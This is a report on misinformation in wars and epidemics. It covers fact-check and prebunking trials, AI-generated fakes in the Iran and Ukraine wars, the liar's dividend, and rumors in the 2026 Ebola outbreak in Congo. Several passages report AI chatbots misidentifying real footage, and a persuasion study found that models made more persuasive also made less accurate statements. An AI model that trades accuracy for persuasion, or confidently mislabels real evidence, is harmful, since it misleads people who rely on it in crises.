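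Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers on the Brazilian experiments, told Scientific American that health agencies do better to work through trusted local institutions and leaders. That fits what Ebola responders reported, but the experiments didn't test it.

Because of this side effect, a trial that measures only belief in false claims can be misleading. Suppose people rate the credibility of false claims at 3 out of 5 and true ones at 4. If a warning lowers both ratings by half a point, people believe falsehoods less but are no better at telling them from true claims. Researchers therefore often measure discernment, the gap between how people treat true and false items. In South Africa, the improvement came from greater doubt about false stories, with no loss of confidence in true ones. Africa Check usually explained how it had reached its verdict, which may have helped people judge stories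 by more than general suspicion.

A discernment score also depends on how heavily researchers weight each kind of mistake. In Kenya and Nigeria, participants lost one point for each false post they shared and gained half a point for each true one. Someone who shared one false post and two true ones scored zero, the same as someone who shared nothing. This weighting is defensible for miracle cures, but it would be a poor choice for reports of shelling, where people may die if their neighbors don't pass on a true report.

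### Corrections that people believe and still act against

In early 2020 a false rumor spread in Japan that toilet paper was about to run out. *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption* compared tweets with sales figures and found that far more people saw the corrections than the rumor. Sales rose and fell with the number of people seeing corrections and reports of empty shelves, and including views of the rumor did little to improve predictions of sales.

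The study concludes that the corrections caused the buying. It was not an experiment, and people may have posted corrections because the shelves were emptying. But the conclusion is plausible, because even shoppers who believe a correction learn from it that the rumor is spreading. If they expect other people to panic, buying early is sensible.

Aid agencies face the same problem whenever supplies are limited, for example if a rumor spreads that a food distribution will run short. Telling everyone the rumor is false could lengthen the line. Showing people how much food is in the warehouse, or guaranteeing each family a ration whenever they arrive, would help more because it would no longer matter what their neighbors believe.

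### Prebunking about refugees and in wartime Ukraine

Prebunking should avoid some of these difficulties because it reaches people before they form a belief. In the fall of 2022, Google ran a campaign in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where false stories were circulating about refugees from Ukraine. According to Google's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, its Jigsaw unit made six videos about two narratives, that refugees were to blame for the rising cost of living and that they were violent. The videos reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in two weeks. They explained techniques such as scapegoating and fear-mongering instead of rebutting particular claims, and were viewed 38 million times (Fortune, 2023).

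Those are figures for reach, and say nothing about whether anyone treated refugees better or stopped forwarding stories about them. Google and Jigsaw later took the same approach in Ukraine itself. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* describes three humorous videos that Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, released with Google and Jigsaw in July 2024, in the middle of the war. Each one taught viewers to recognize a technique:

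- emotional manipulation, such as playing on people's exhaustion with the war
- decontextualization, which means presenting real information out of context
- astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement

In randomized surveys on YouTube and Meta's platforms, Ukrainian viewers were on average 8.7% better at recalling a technique and recognizing it in a headline. The best video, on astroturfing, produced a 17.8% improvement. Similar campaigns had averaged 5.4% in Germany, 1.8% in Indonesia and 1.5% across five European Union countries. Moonshot attributes the Ukrainian result partly to popular local influencers and to choosing techniques that Ukrainians often encounter.

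This is encouraging because it shows that people will watch and learn from such videos during a war. But the organizers evaluated their own campaign, and they measured only whether viewers recognized what the video had just taught them. The published results don't include how often viewers saw manipulation where there was none. This error matters in Ukraine because a true report of a missile strike is as frightening as a false one, and someone who has learned to distrust frightening messages might hesitate before going to a shelter. Moonshot notes that Russian disinformation has also been used to keep people from seeking safety. A useful test would include real and fake air raid warnings and count how often viewers believed the fake ones or dismissed the real ones.

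### Fact-checks in countries at war

The best evidence on debunking during a war comes from five simultaneous experiments in Ukraine, Russia, Belarus, Estonia and Kazakhstan. Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*, recruited 3,946 people online in November and December 2022. Participants were randomly assigned to read fact-checks of none, some or all of three false claims that favored Russia, and then rated the claims. They read real fact-checks in Russian, which addressed claims such as that Ukraine was raising money for an atomic bomb or that footage of atrocities in the town of Bucha was fake.

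Reading a fact-check reduced belief in the claim by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The effect came mainly from Russia and Ukraine; without the Ukrainian participants it would have been 43% smaller. One fact-check in Kazakhstan made people more likely to believe the claim. The number of fact-checks people read did not affect which side they supported.

Porter and colleagues suggest that people close to a conflict may be better at separating truth from fiction. A simpler explanation for the Ukrainian result is that Ukrainians would have liked to hear that an enemy's propaganda was false. *Information battleground*, an experiment with Ukrainians before the full-scale invasion of 2022, found that those who perceived more conflict between their country and Russia were more likely to believe and share false news that made Russia look bad. Correcting false stories of that kind would be a harder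 test, but Porter and colleagues didn't include any. Their Russian result is more impressive, because Russian participants became more accurate about claims that flattered their own government.

The fact-checks didn't change people's loyalties, but that may not matter to an aid agency. A clinic can treat patients from both sides as long as they believe it is safe to come. However, none of the fifteen claims was about whether a service or a road was safe, so the experiments don't show whether people would accept a correction about something they might have to act on that day.

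### How long the effects last

| Where | People measured | Main effect | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 868 survey replies | 7 points more correct answers | 3 days after the message |
| Kenya and Nigeria | 10,531 | 2.3 points less willingness to share false posts | In the same survey |
| Ukraine, Russia and three neighbors | 3,946 | Belief down 0.21 on a five-point scale | In the same survey |
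| South Africa | 4,543 | Discernment up 0.06 standard deviations | At the end of six months of fact-checks |

Three of these four results come from people who had read the correction minutes or a few days earlier. According to *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, most studies of COVID-19 corrections paid little attention to how long the effects lasted. When researchers retested participants after a single correction or lesson, the effects had usually shrunk a good deal within a few weeks. If the effect of a fact-check halved every two weeks, for example, the 0.21-point effect in the wartime experiments would be less than 0.03 points after six weeks.

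*One Dose Is Not Enough* reports that a correction about COVID-19 did less good when misinformation followed it, as nearly always happens in a real crisis. Evidence from South Africa gives some support for repeating corrections, but the final survey there came just after the fact-checks stopped, so it could not show how long the effects lasted. Bowles (2022), in *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, registered a plan to measure the effects again about nine months later. Results over that period would be useful in a long epidemic, when an agency has to decide how often it can repeat a correction before people tire of it, as may have happened with Kubatana.

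### From online samples to people under fire

The trials in Africa and Brazil are unusual. A 2024 review by Blair and colleagues found that more than 80% of misinformation studies focused on richer countries. Offer-Westort and colleagues point out that some methods that worked in the United States, Canada and Europe had mixed results in India and Pakistan, possibly because people there had less experience with digital media. In their own trial, participants with below-average digital literacy were willing to share 51.5% of false posts, compared with 41.4% for other participants.

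Even the trials closest to humanitarian work reached only people with a phone, a connection and time for a survey. In South Africa, 76% of participants lived in cities and 89% had secondary education. None of the samples included displaced families who hear rumors at places like water points, in languages no fact-checker uses.

The finding that corrections reduce false beliefs probably carries over best, since it held even in Russia and Ukraine during the war. The size of the effect depends heavily on who issues the correction. Kubatana's subscribers had signed up to hear from it, whereas many people in Beni and Butembo distrusted the health workers who came in 2018. An agency that people distrust should expect effects no larger than those measured in Zimbabwe.

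Changes in behavior carry over least well from trials to real crises, and fear is only part of the reason. If a family hears that armed men are coming, and being caught in an attack would be 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing, the family should leave if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 5%. A correction that lowers its estimate from 60% to 20% would be an excellent result in any of these trials, but the family would still be right to go. To change the decision, the agency would have to be far more convincing or make waiting less dangerous, for example by promising a second message in time to get out.

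For slower problems, such as rumors about vaccines, agencies could run more trials like the one in Zimbabwe and count clinic visits instead of survey answers. They couldn't run such a trial on a warning about shelling, because nobody should get that warning late. For the most urgent rumors, agencies will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as comparisons of what people did where the message happened to arrive in time and where it didn't.

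## What generative AI adds in wartime

People in Tehran received warnings of that kind in June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. Israel told residents to leave parts of the city, but its notices described the areas vaguely or wrongly, and some arrived in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and fake official messages circulated alongside the real ones, according to Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026).

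Much of this confusion would have arisen without AI, because few people in Tehran trusted either government to begin with. To find out what AI adds, it helps to consider its possible effects separately. AI may make fakes cheaper, more numerous, more realistic, available in more languages or better aimed at particular people, and it may also make people doubt true reports. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but others are still mostly predictions.

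### How much false content is synthetic

The best counts of false wartime content come from fact-checkers. *Ballistic Fakes*, an Israel Internet Association study of the June 2025 war, covers 592 fact-checks by 50 organizations in 23 countries. According to The Jerusalem Post, about a fifth of the false content came from AI tools, and more than 70% was real material taken out of context. One video presented as an Iranian attack on oil refineries in Haifa, for example, showed a 2015 firefighting drill in China.

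The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates fact-checkers across Europe, publishes a monthly count covering all subjects. The first row of the table comes from the Israeli study, and the other figures come from EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

| Period | Fact-checks counted | Share about AI content |
|---|---|---|
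| June 2025 | 592, on the Israel-Iran war | About 20% |
| January 2026 | EU, all subjects | 20% |
| February 2026 | EU, all subjects | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690, EU, all subjects | 20% |
| May 2026 | EU, all subjects | 11% |
| June 2026 | 1,361, EU, all subjects | 15% |

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, so March was the first full month of a much larger war. The AI share rose by three points but only equaled January's record. In June the Iran war accounted for 1% of fact-checks, and EDMO thinks AI content increased mainly because of fake videos of World Cup fans.

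EDMO doesn't report what share of its members' articles on the war covered AI content, but its totals set an upper limit. In March its members published 338 articles on AI content and 665 on the war. Even if all 338 had been about the war, they would have made up 51% of the 665, so at least 327 articles dealt with war stories that didn't involve AI.

Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, and they may miss more synthetic items than recycled ones, because a search can find the original of a recycled photograph but may find no match for a synthetic one. A count of articles also gives the same weight to a clip that 500 people saw as to one that 5 million saw.

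Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* instead measures how often AI is mentioned in the notes that volunteers on X write about posts they consider misleading. About 1.5% of the notes mentioned AI around the 2024 US election, compared with 7% to 8% in early 2026. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that people encountered AI-generated content more often. The search terms included "bot", so the count included complaints about automated accounts, and it would also include a note defending a real video against claims that it was AI-generated.

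People still present old footage as new during wars. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, had identified 169 false claims about the 2026 Iran war by November 13. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift from misrepresented footage to AI images, without giving percentages. But people who claimed in March that missiles had hit an American aircraft carrier used a photograph from 2013 and a video from June 2025. *Russia publishes old videos to deny Ukrainian liberation of frontline settlements* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Russia's Defense Ministry presented its own clips from 2025 as new in September 2026.

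### Captured towns in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides a rare comparison between a fake made by hand and the same fake made with AI. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had been slipping into towns their army didn't hold and filming themselves with a flag, so that people who map the front line from online videos would mark those towns as taken. Ukrainian officers say their forces usually kill these soldiers.

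In June 2026 some Russian units and military bloggers began adding the soldier and the flag with AI instead. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, explains the method in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). Someone probably films the real town first and gives the footage to a video generator such as Sora or Seedance. Editors then cut between a close-up of the soldier and a wide view, and move the camera so that viewers see him only briefly. Since the streets and roofs are real, the location will match when anyone checks it.

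ISW found at least 35 suspected AI videos between June 1 and August 30, and detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. The monthly number rose from at least 8 in June to 13 in July and 14 in August. That is about one video every two or three days, though ISW thinks the true total is higher. The main advantage was safety, because a unit could now claim a town without sending soldiers there.

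In October, commanders told President Putin that Russia had taken the town of Dobropillya. Russia's Defense Ministry circulated a video of a soldier waving a flag from a window there, which the Financial Times reported on on November 9. In one fragment, the flag suddenly changes position, as if someone had attached it to the pole by the other edge. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the report, *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces were still defending the town nearly three weeks after Putin announced its capture. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes another suspect clip, of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka, that appeared on November 15.

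Some of the videos may be meant for the Russian army itself. ISW suspects that some units use them to convince superiors that the units have met a deadline. After a clip from the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz showed an impossibly large soldier who then vanished, a Russian source claimed that a general had dismissed the regiment's commander. Someone familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that false reports pass up the chain of command until headquarters issues orders for positions its troops don't hold.

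ISW describes the videos as both a grassroots effort and part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both can be true if individual units make the videos and the ministry reposts the ones it likes. On July 4, while suspected AI videos from the town of Kostyantynivka were circulating, Putin stressed the town's supposed capture in a call with President Trump, though he probably would have done so without the videos. ISW presents no evidence that any of the videos led civilians to flee or stay, although families near the front would have good reason to care who held the next town.

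### Cheaper text and larger campaigns

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares articles from before and after a website with Russian links, which posed as an American news outlet, adopted generative AI. After its operators began rewriting articles with an OpenAI model in 2023, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Participants in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. Such before-and-after measurements are harder to find than the common industry claim that one operator can now produce hundreds of articles in minutes.

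The largest figure for video comes from Sensity AI, which identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos in a Russian campaign, according to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*. Sensity sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and the Ukrainian agency that publicized the figure belongs to one of the warring governments. Even an accurate total would not show how many people watched the videos.

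### Realism and reach

The Russian flag videos contained obvious mistakes, such as a flag melting into a roof. Several Russian military bloggers mocked them, but the Defense Ministry shared some of them anyway. A fake that fails close inspection can still convince viewers who want the claim to be true or who watch for three seconds on a phone.

In a war, even journalists may accept weaker evidence than usual. During the Iran wars of 2025 and 2026, major Israeli broadcasters aired old videos, AI-generated clips and, in one case, flight simulator footage that they presented as real bombing, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR). Better generators will produce fewer visible flaws, such as melting flags, but some of the broadcasters' errors, such as airing old videos, didn't depend on AI.

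An item's reach often depends on who posts it. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission on behalf of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, gives two examples from June 2025. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, posted an AI image of missile strikes with a verse from the Quran, and it got more than 6 million views. Some viewers presumably took it as an illustration. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI video of a neat strike on the gates of Tehran's Evin prison. The real attack did much more damage than the video showed and killed civilians. The video mattered because it gave a government's version of an event that might have broken the laws of war.

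A fake that few people see can also become news. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 fact-checked items, including a fake video in which a Conservative member of Parliament announced he was joining another party. The video had only about 2,000 views, but the press covered it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

During the brief war between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person) showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. A month later, another showed Pakistan's defense minister claiming that his country had warned Iran of Israel's attack. Stockwell worries that such videos could draw other countries into a war, but notes that these two would have needed far more attention to do so. The risk is plausible and serious, but it has not been demonstrated.

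### Languages and wars that get less attention

Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a clip that Spanish fact-checkers found in the first days of the 2026 war. It combined a real image of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, with a synthetic voice speaking Farsi, a language he doesn't know. The lip movements were slightly off. The likely audience was Iranians, many of whom couldn't easily check the clip under a blackout.

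An early case from Sudan shows how hard such audio can be to trace. In October 2023 the BBC reported on a TikTok account that had posted what it called leaked recordings of the former president, Omar al-Bashir, who had not appeared in public for a year. The recordings had hundreds of thousands of views. A listener recognized the words from a political commentator's live broadcasts, and the BBC concluded that someone had probably used software to make the commentator's voice sound like Bashir's. Without that listener, the source of the words would have been difficult to prove.

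There is no count for Sudan like the ones for Iran. Such counts depend on fact-checkers, who are scarce in many war zones and languages. Even in Israel, only two fact-checking groups were active in June 2025. They published 58 checks, none in Arabic, although Arabs make up about a fifth of the population. A war may have few fact-checks because there are few fakes or because nobody is looking for them.

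Chatbots can also cause confusion by misidentifying real footage. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) reports that during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, X's chatbot Grok identified an old video of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani air base.

### Can AI persuade people?

Experiments show that AI-written text can change opinions. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues gave Americans articles based on real Iranian and Russian propaganda. Among people who read no article, 24% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original article and about 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Human editing of GPT-3's output closed that gap.

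Personal targeting seems to add less to persuasiveness than people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model personal details about the person increased its effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training the model to persuade and telling it to offer plenty of facts and evidence increased its effect more. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

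The same ability can also be used to correct false beliefs. Stockwell describes a trial of DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with people who believe conspiracy theories. Talking with it reduced about 2,000 participants' confidence in their theory by 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months.

These results are hard to apply to a war. The participants had agreed to read an article or hold a conversation, while someone scrolling for news of a bombardment may ignore both. Only 3% of the false content in the Israeli study of the June 2025 war was text, and the rest was video or images. The results could become more relevant if propagandists ran chatbots that talked to people one at a time in private, but the Russian videos that Sensity found were tailored to broad groups, such as soldiers, civilians and Western audiences. Propagandists tailored material to such groups long before AI.

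### The liar's dividend

People who know that convincing fakes exist can more easily dismiss authentic evidence. This gives an advantage, called the liar's dividend, to anyone the evidence would embarrass. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, told Michigan Public (2025) that a person caught on video is more likely to be believed if they claim the video is fake.

On February 28, 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts run by government opponents abroad immediately labeled it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Grok also misidentified real footage of the ruined school as coming from Pakistan or Afghanistan, EDMO reported.

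Some people who rejected the photograph may have been sincere. The Iranian state had dismissed evidence of its own violence for decades, and its opponents had learned not to trust the government. "Liar's dividend" is a slightly misleading name here, because nobody had to plan a lie. The doubt still helped those responsible for the strike and left bereaved families having to prove that their children were dead.

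Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In May 2025 he posted a photograph asking for money to feed his family, and users of the social network Bluesky noticed garbled English words on his blanket, including "pealistic". AI image generators often misspelled words, so they concluded that scammers had invented him. The blanket came from a local market, but Ismail's photos and video of it didn't convince his accusers. Novak (2025), in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, used a video call, his identity card and other evidence to confirm that he existed.

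The user who led the accusations later gave Novak an explanation, saying that people who see equal numbers of real and synthetic images in one place start to assume the same mix everywhere. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose garbled text appears in 10% of synthetic images and 1% of real photographs from Gaza, so that seeing it multiplies the odds of a fake by 10. Someone who starts out thinking that half of all such images are fake will then be 91% sure that an image with garbled text is fake. If only 5% are fake, the correct figure is about 34%, and the image is still more likely to be real.

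Netanyahu was better placed to answer the same charge than a displaced person raising money from a tent, who usually has no outside witnesses. In March 2026, rumors spread that he was dead, and people called real videos of him AI-generated, including one from March 15 in which he joked about the rumors. One of the better detectors rated a real video of him in a café as more than 95% likely to be synthetic, according to iAfrica. Reuters confirmed the video by comparing the background with older footage of the café, which had also posted its own pictures of the visit.

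The flag videos in Ukraine may also make this kind of denial easier. Once both sides know that soldiers can fake their presence in a town, a real soldier's video is weaker proof that he was there. RFE/RL's *'Not AI'* reports that after Russia claimed a town near Kupyansk, a Ukrainian officer posted videos of himself walking there, and Russians said the videos were AI-generated.

Doubting true information is most dangerous when the information is a warning. In June 2025, some Iranians thought their government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the effects of the strikes themselves, and many distrusted Israel's evacuation notices. The family in the earlier example should leave if the chance of an attack is above 5%. If nine out of ten alerts are fake, a new alert still has a 10% chance of being real, so the family should leave. But it would have to flee ten times, on average, for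 each real attack, which few families could manage.

Researchers do not yet know how often people reject true evidence. The best experiments are in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), in which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a report misinformation regained some support when the report was written, but not when it was on video. The data were collected between 2020 and 2022, before ordinary people could generate realistic video with sound. False denials of video may well be more effective now, so someone should repeat the experiment.

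### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that concerns about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They considered whether AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalization of false content. False content was already abundant, they reasoned, but most people saw little of it because they didn't look for it, and producing more would not increase demand. They also argued that recycled photographs already deceive people and that polish can make a fake look less authentic. Personalization requires data on individuals and a way to reach them, which a text generator doesn't provide, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the argument, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*.

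Much of what has happened since supports them. AI content made up between 11% and 20% of European fact-checks in the months of 2026 for which figures were published, even though anyone could make a convincing video by then. Crude flag videos spread as widely as polished ones might have. The experiments with chatbots found little benefit from using personal details. Ministers and official channels that already had large audiences spread several of the fakes with the greatest reach, which supports the claim that distribution matters more than production.

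The argument about demand fits peacetime politics better than it fits war. When bombing starts, a great many people who normally ignore the news want it immediately, but reliable reports take hours or days. In March 2026 the war on Iran was the subject of 39% of all European fact-checks. The subject is very important and there is very little clear evidence, which are the conditions Allport and Postman associated with rumor. Easy production matters more in these conditions because someone can supply a picture of an event within minutes, before any photographer gets there. Accounts that earn money from views have a reason to supply one whichever side they favor.

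The Alan Turing Institute's *Adding Fuel to the Fire* (2026), which Stockwell wrote with Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, gives a more worrying assessment. It identifies at least 15 crises since July 2024 in which AI-related threats, including deepfakes, bot networks and misleading chatbots, played a part. But this list can't show how those crises would have gone without AI. AI-generated anti-Muslim songs and images circulated during the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, but a parliamentary inquiry blamed the lack of facts about the suspect for letting misinformation grow. An early official statement might have done more good than removing every synthetic image.

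An argument about demand is a weaker answer to the liar's dividend. Simon and his colleagues are probably right that most people who come across a fake will ignore it, but a person can ignore every fake and still learn from the news that fakes are common. Saeed Ismail's accusers were trying to avoid being fooled, and hadn't fallen for any false story about Gaza.

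## Rumors in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo

Fact-checkers and foreign reporters followed the wars in Iran and Ukraine closely and had a great deal of video to check. The war in eastern Congo gets less of their attention, and many rumors there spread by word of mouth. On May 15, 2026, laboratory tests confirmed Ebola in Ituri province. The outbreak that followed is the first large one since realistic AI video became cheap, so it is a good case for studying what AI adds to rumors in an epidemic.

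### From one town to eight provinces

The Bundibugyo virus caused the outbreak. This type of Ebola has no approved vaccine or specific treatment, so doctors mainly give fluids and treat complications. By December 2, Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases, including 6,209 deaths, across eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Ituri and neighboring North Kivu still accounted for more than 90% of new cases.

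By July 30, WHO had counted 3,605 confirmed cases, already more than in the whole 2018 to 2020 outbreak. By August 26 it had counted 5,794, an average of 81 new cases a day since July 30. The average from then until December 2 was 69 a day, so the epidemic slowed a little but did not come under control.

The virus reached Uganda almost immediately, and Kampala had two confirmed cases by May 16. Uganda declared its outbreak over on July 28 after 20 cases and two deaths, according to *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026). Kenya found its first imported case in early October and then a second, according to Outbreak Observatory's *Ebola*. On October 21, *Trust and the “Ebola business”* (Honigsbaum, 2026) mentioned reports that nine Kenyans had caught the virus, in addition to a businessman who died in Nairobi.

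Rumors about the outbreak were spreading in Kenya months before the virus arrived. In late May, people there were arguing about isolation centers, an air base and alleged agreements with the United States, according to WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026).

### Factual posts and angry comments

The most detailed record of what Congolese people wrote online comes from Insecurity Insight, a Swiss organization that tracks threats to aid work. Its analysts downloaded public posts about Ebola from accounts in Congo, nearly all on X and Facebook, and read the comments under posts that drew many replies. The first edition, *Ebola Business* (2026), covers May 14 to 18. The analysts found no harmful information in the 819 posts, many of which came from news outlets, journalists and health institutions.

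By contrast, about 35% of the 1,246 comments contained a harmful or misleading narrative. About 15% of all comments expressed open hatred or death wishes toward ethnic groups, mainly Rwandans and Tutsi, and about 12% denied that Ebola existed or accused the authorities of inventing it. But the analysts found no coordinated campaign and no clear calls to attack health workers.

Later editions found the same split between posts and comments. Insecurity Insight's *Ebola, a Disease Created by White People* (2026) found that from June 9 to 15, about 85% of posts were on X but 89% of comments were on Facebook. Someone who sampled only posts on X would have seen mostly accurate news.

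*The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026), a report for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, found that health authorities and established media dominated the discussion on X in May, based on a sample of about 30,000 posts. But it also found that claims about bioweapons and medical experiments on Africans were common in comments under reports by international media such as the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Anyone in the world can comment there, so those comments are weaker evidence of opinion in Congo than the threads Insecurity Insight examined.

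### How 35% became 6%

Insecurity Insight's later editions put the harmful share for May 14 to 18 at about 6%, not 35%. The table shows the later figures, from Insecurity Insight's *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Public posts | Comments | Harmful comments, by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14–18 | 819 | 1,246 | About 6% |
| May 18–24 | 2,607 | 1,724 | About 3% |
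| May 25–June 1 | 3,166 | 3,890 | About 4% |
| June 2–8 | 1,608 | 3,235 | About 3% |
| June 9–15 | 1,775 | 3,282 | About 5% |
| June 15–22 | 1,547 | 4,382 | About 2% |

The analysts had changed their method. The first figure apparently reflects the judgment of people who read the comments. The analysts kept reading every comment but had no time to label each one, so they switched to counting comments that contained certain keywords, and applied that count to every edition, including the first. Of the first edition's 1,246 comments, 35% is about 436 and 6% is about 75, so the keywords missed roughly 360 comments that the first edition had treated as harmful.

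Insecurity Insight calls the keyword figure an approximate minimum, because keyword searches miss sarcasm and hints. One commenter wrote only "Embezzlement in progress" with laughing faces. A search for a phrase like "Ebola business" would miss that accusation.

Sarcasm can't explain the whole gap. In the first edition, open hate speech alone made up 15% of comments, more than twice the later total, and the keyword count was supposed to include hate speech. The keyword list may have lacked some of the insults and spellings people used, since commenters mix French with Lingala and Swahili. Or the analysts may have started to define harm more narrowly. An agency that compared the 35% from the first edition with the 3% for the following week would think the problem had almost disappeared.

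Using one method throughout makes weeks easier to compare, but the harmful share also depends on what else people are commenting on. It fell from 5% to 2% in mid-June, partly because football and politics dominated the discussion. One statement by the opposition politician Martin Fayulu about the World Cup drew 1,160 comments. The number of harmful comments also fell, from about 164 to about 88. But in the same edition the analysts lowered the minimum for including a Facebook post from 50 comments to 15, so they were reading a different set of threads.

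None of these percentages measures what Congolese people believe. In May, UNICEF surveyed about 50,000 people in Congo through U-Report, its messaging service. *Myths and misinformation* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) reports that about one in five did not believe the disease existed, and 64% did not understand how it spreads. U-Report users aren't a random sample either, but the survey suggests that disbelief was more common than the comments implied, and that many people who accepted the disease was real still didn't know how to avoid it.

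### The "Ebola business"

The most persistent rumor was that the outbreak was a way to make money. In one version, Ebola doesn't exist and officials invented it to attract donations. In the other, the disease is real but the government, WHO and aid agencies are using it to steal. Meeting a survivor or seeing a laboratory test may persuade someone who believes the first version that Ebola exists, but it isn't evidence of how the money was spent.

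Announcements of new funding reliably set off the accusation. From June 9 to 15, about 30% of comments under posts about funding or case numbers contained a harmful narrative, compared with less than 4% in the much larger discussions of a US travel ban. Insecurity Insight advises agencies to announce what the money will achieve as well as the amount. This is sensible, but it works only if people later see the results.

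People had good reasons to ask about money. The national doctors' union went on strike in June, when frontline staff had reportedly gone five to six months without pay. By October, donors had paid out $964 million for the response, and Honigsbaum links to a Reuters report that Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, said more than $700 million was unaccounted for in Congo. That money may not have been stolen, but a health worker can't honestly assure a neighbor that all the money reached patients. Paying the staff and publishing the accounts would be a better answer than another message about rumors.

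In June an aid organization warned of "dangerous gaps" in the Ebola response, and the government's spokesman, Patrick Muyaya, called the warning alarmist. Most commenters who replied criticized the government rather than the organization, and many accused the government of corruption.

Another rumor tied the outbreak to the World Cup. On May 18, a month before Congo's team was due to play in Houston, the US embassy in Kinshasa stopped processing visa applications. Commenters concluded that Americans had invented the epidemic to keep Congolese people away. One predicted that Ebola would end after the tournament and told others to save a screenshot. The prediction was wrong, since most of the confirmed cases came after the final in July. But Insecurity Insight had warned in June that believers could take a fall in cases as proof of a hoax and a rise as proof that it was continuing.

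Officials created some of the confusion. They told the public that this type of Ebola had no treatment, and then announced that patients had recovered. Commenters asked what had cured them, and some suspected that the authorities were hiding a medicine. Some patients recover because fluids and good nursing keep them alive while their bodies fight the virus. WHO's first message in Liberia in 2014, that Ebola had no cure, had caused similar trouble.

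### Rumors that began in speech

In the experience of Ange Kasongo, who founded the Congolese fact-checking group Balobaki Check, rural rumors begin in conversation and reach social media later. Kasongo told Nehring and Sittig about conversations with miners in which some blamed a ghost coffin for the disease and others said that a mine manager was sacrificing people by injection to appease the earth. By May 25, Balobaki Check was reporting on popular TikTok videos that accused Congo's president, Félix Tshisekedi, of ordering a virologist to create the disease.

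In Bunia, Ituri's capital, analysts from the aid organization Mercy Corps heard rumors blaming the Hema or Nande communities for bringing Ebola. Such rumors are dangerous in a region where ethnic groups have fought for decades. In mid-June, almost no online comments linked the disease to an ethnic group, so someone following only social media would probably have missed these rumors. Mercy Corps advised responders never to connect the disease with a community and to have leaders from different groups deliver messages together.

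Radio better reflects what people near the outbreak were hearing. Insecurity Insight examined 508 clips from six stations, broadcast from June 15 to 22 and supplied by the monitoring company Rootwise. In these clips, false claims came up only when hosts, doctors, clergy or survivors repeated them to correct them. In the first weeks after May 15, broadcasters mostly answered claims that Ebola was witchcraft or a curse. By late June, they more often answered claims that people had made the virus or that organizations had invented the outbreak for money.

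That week, many online commenters wrote about corruption, unpaid staff and the government's spending, while outright denial and conspiracy theories made up only 1% to 2% of comments. Insecurity Insight concludes that the stations were answering questions their online audience was no longer asking.

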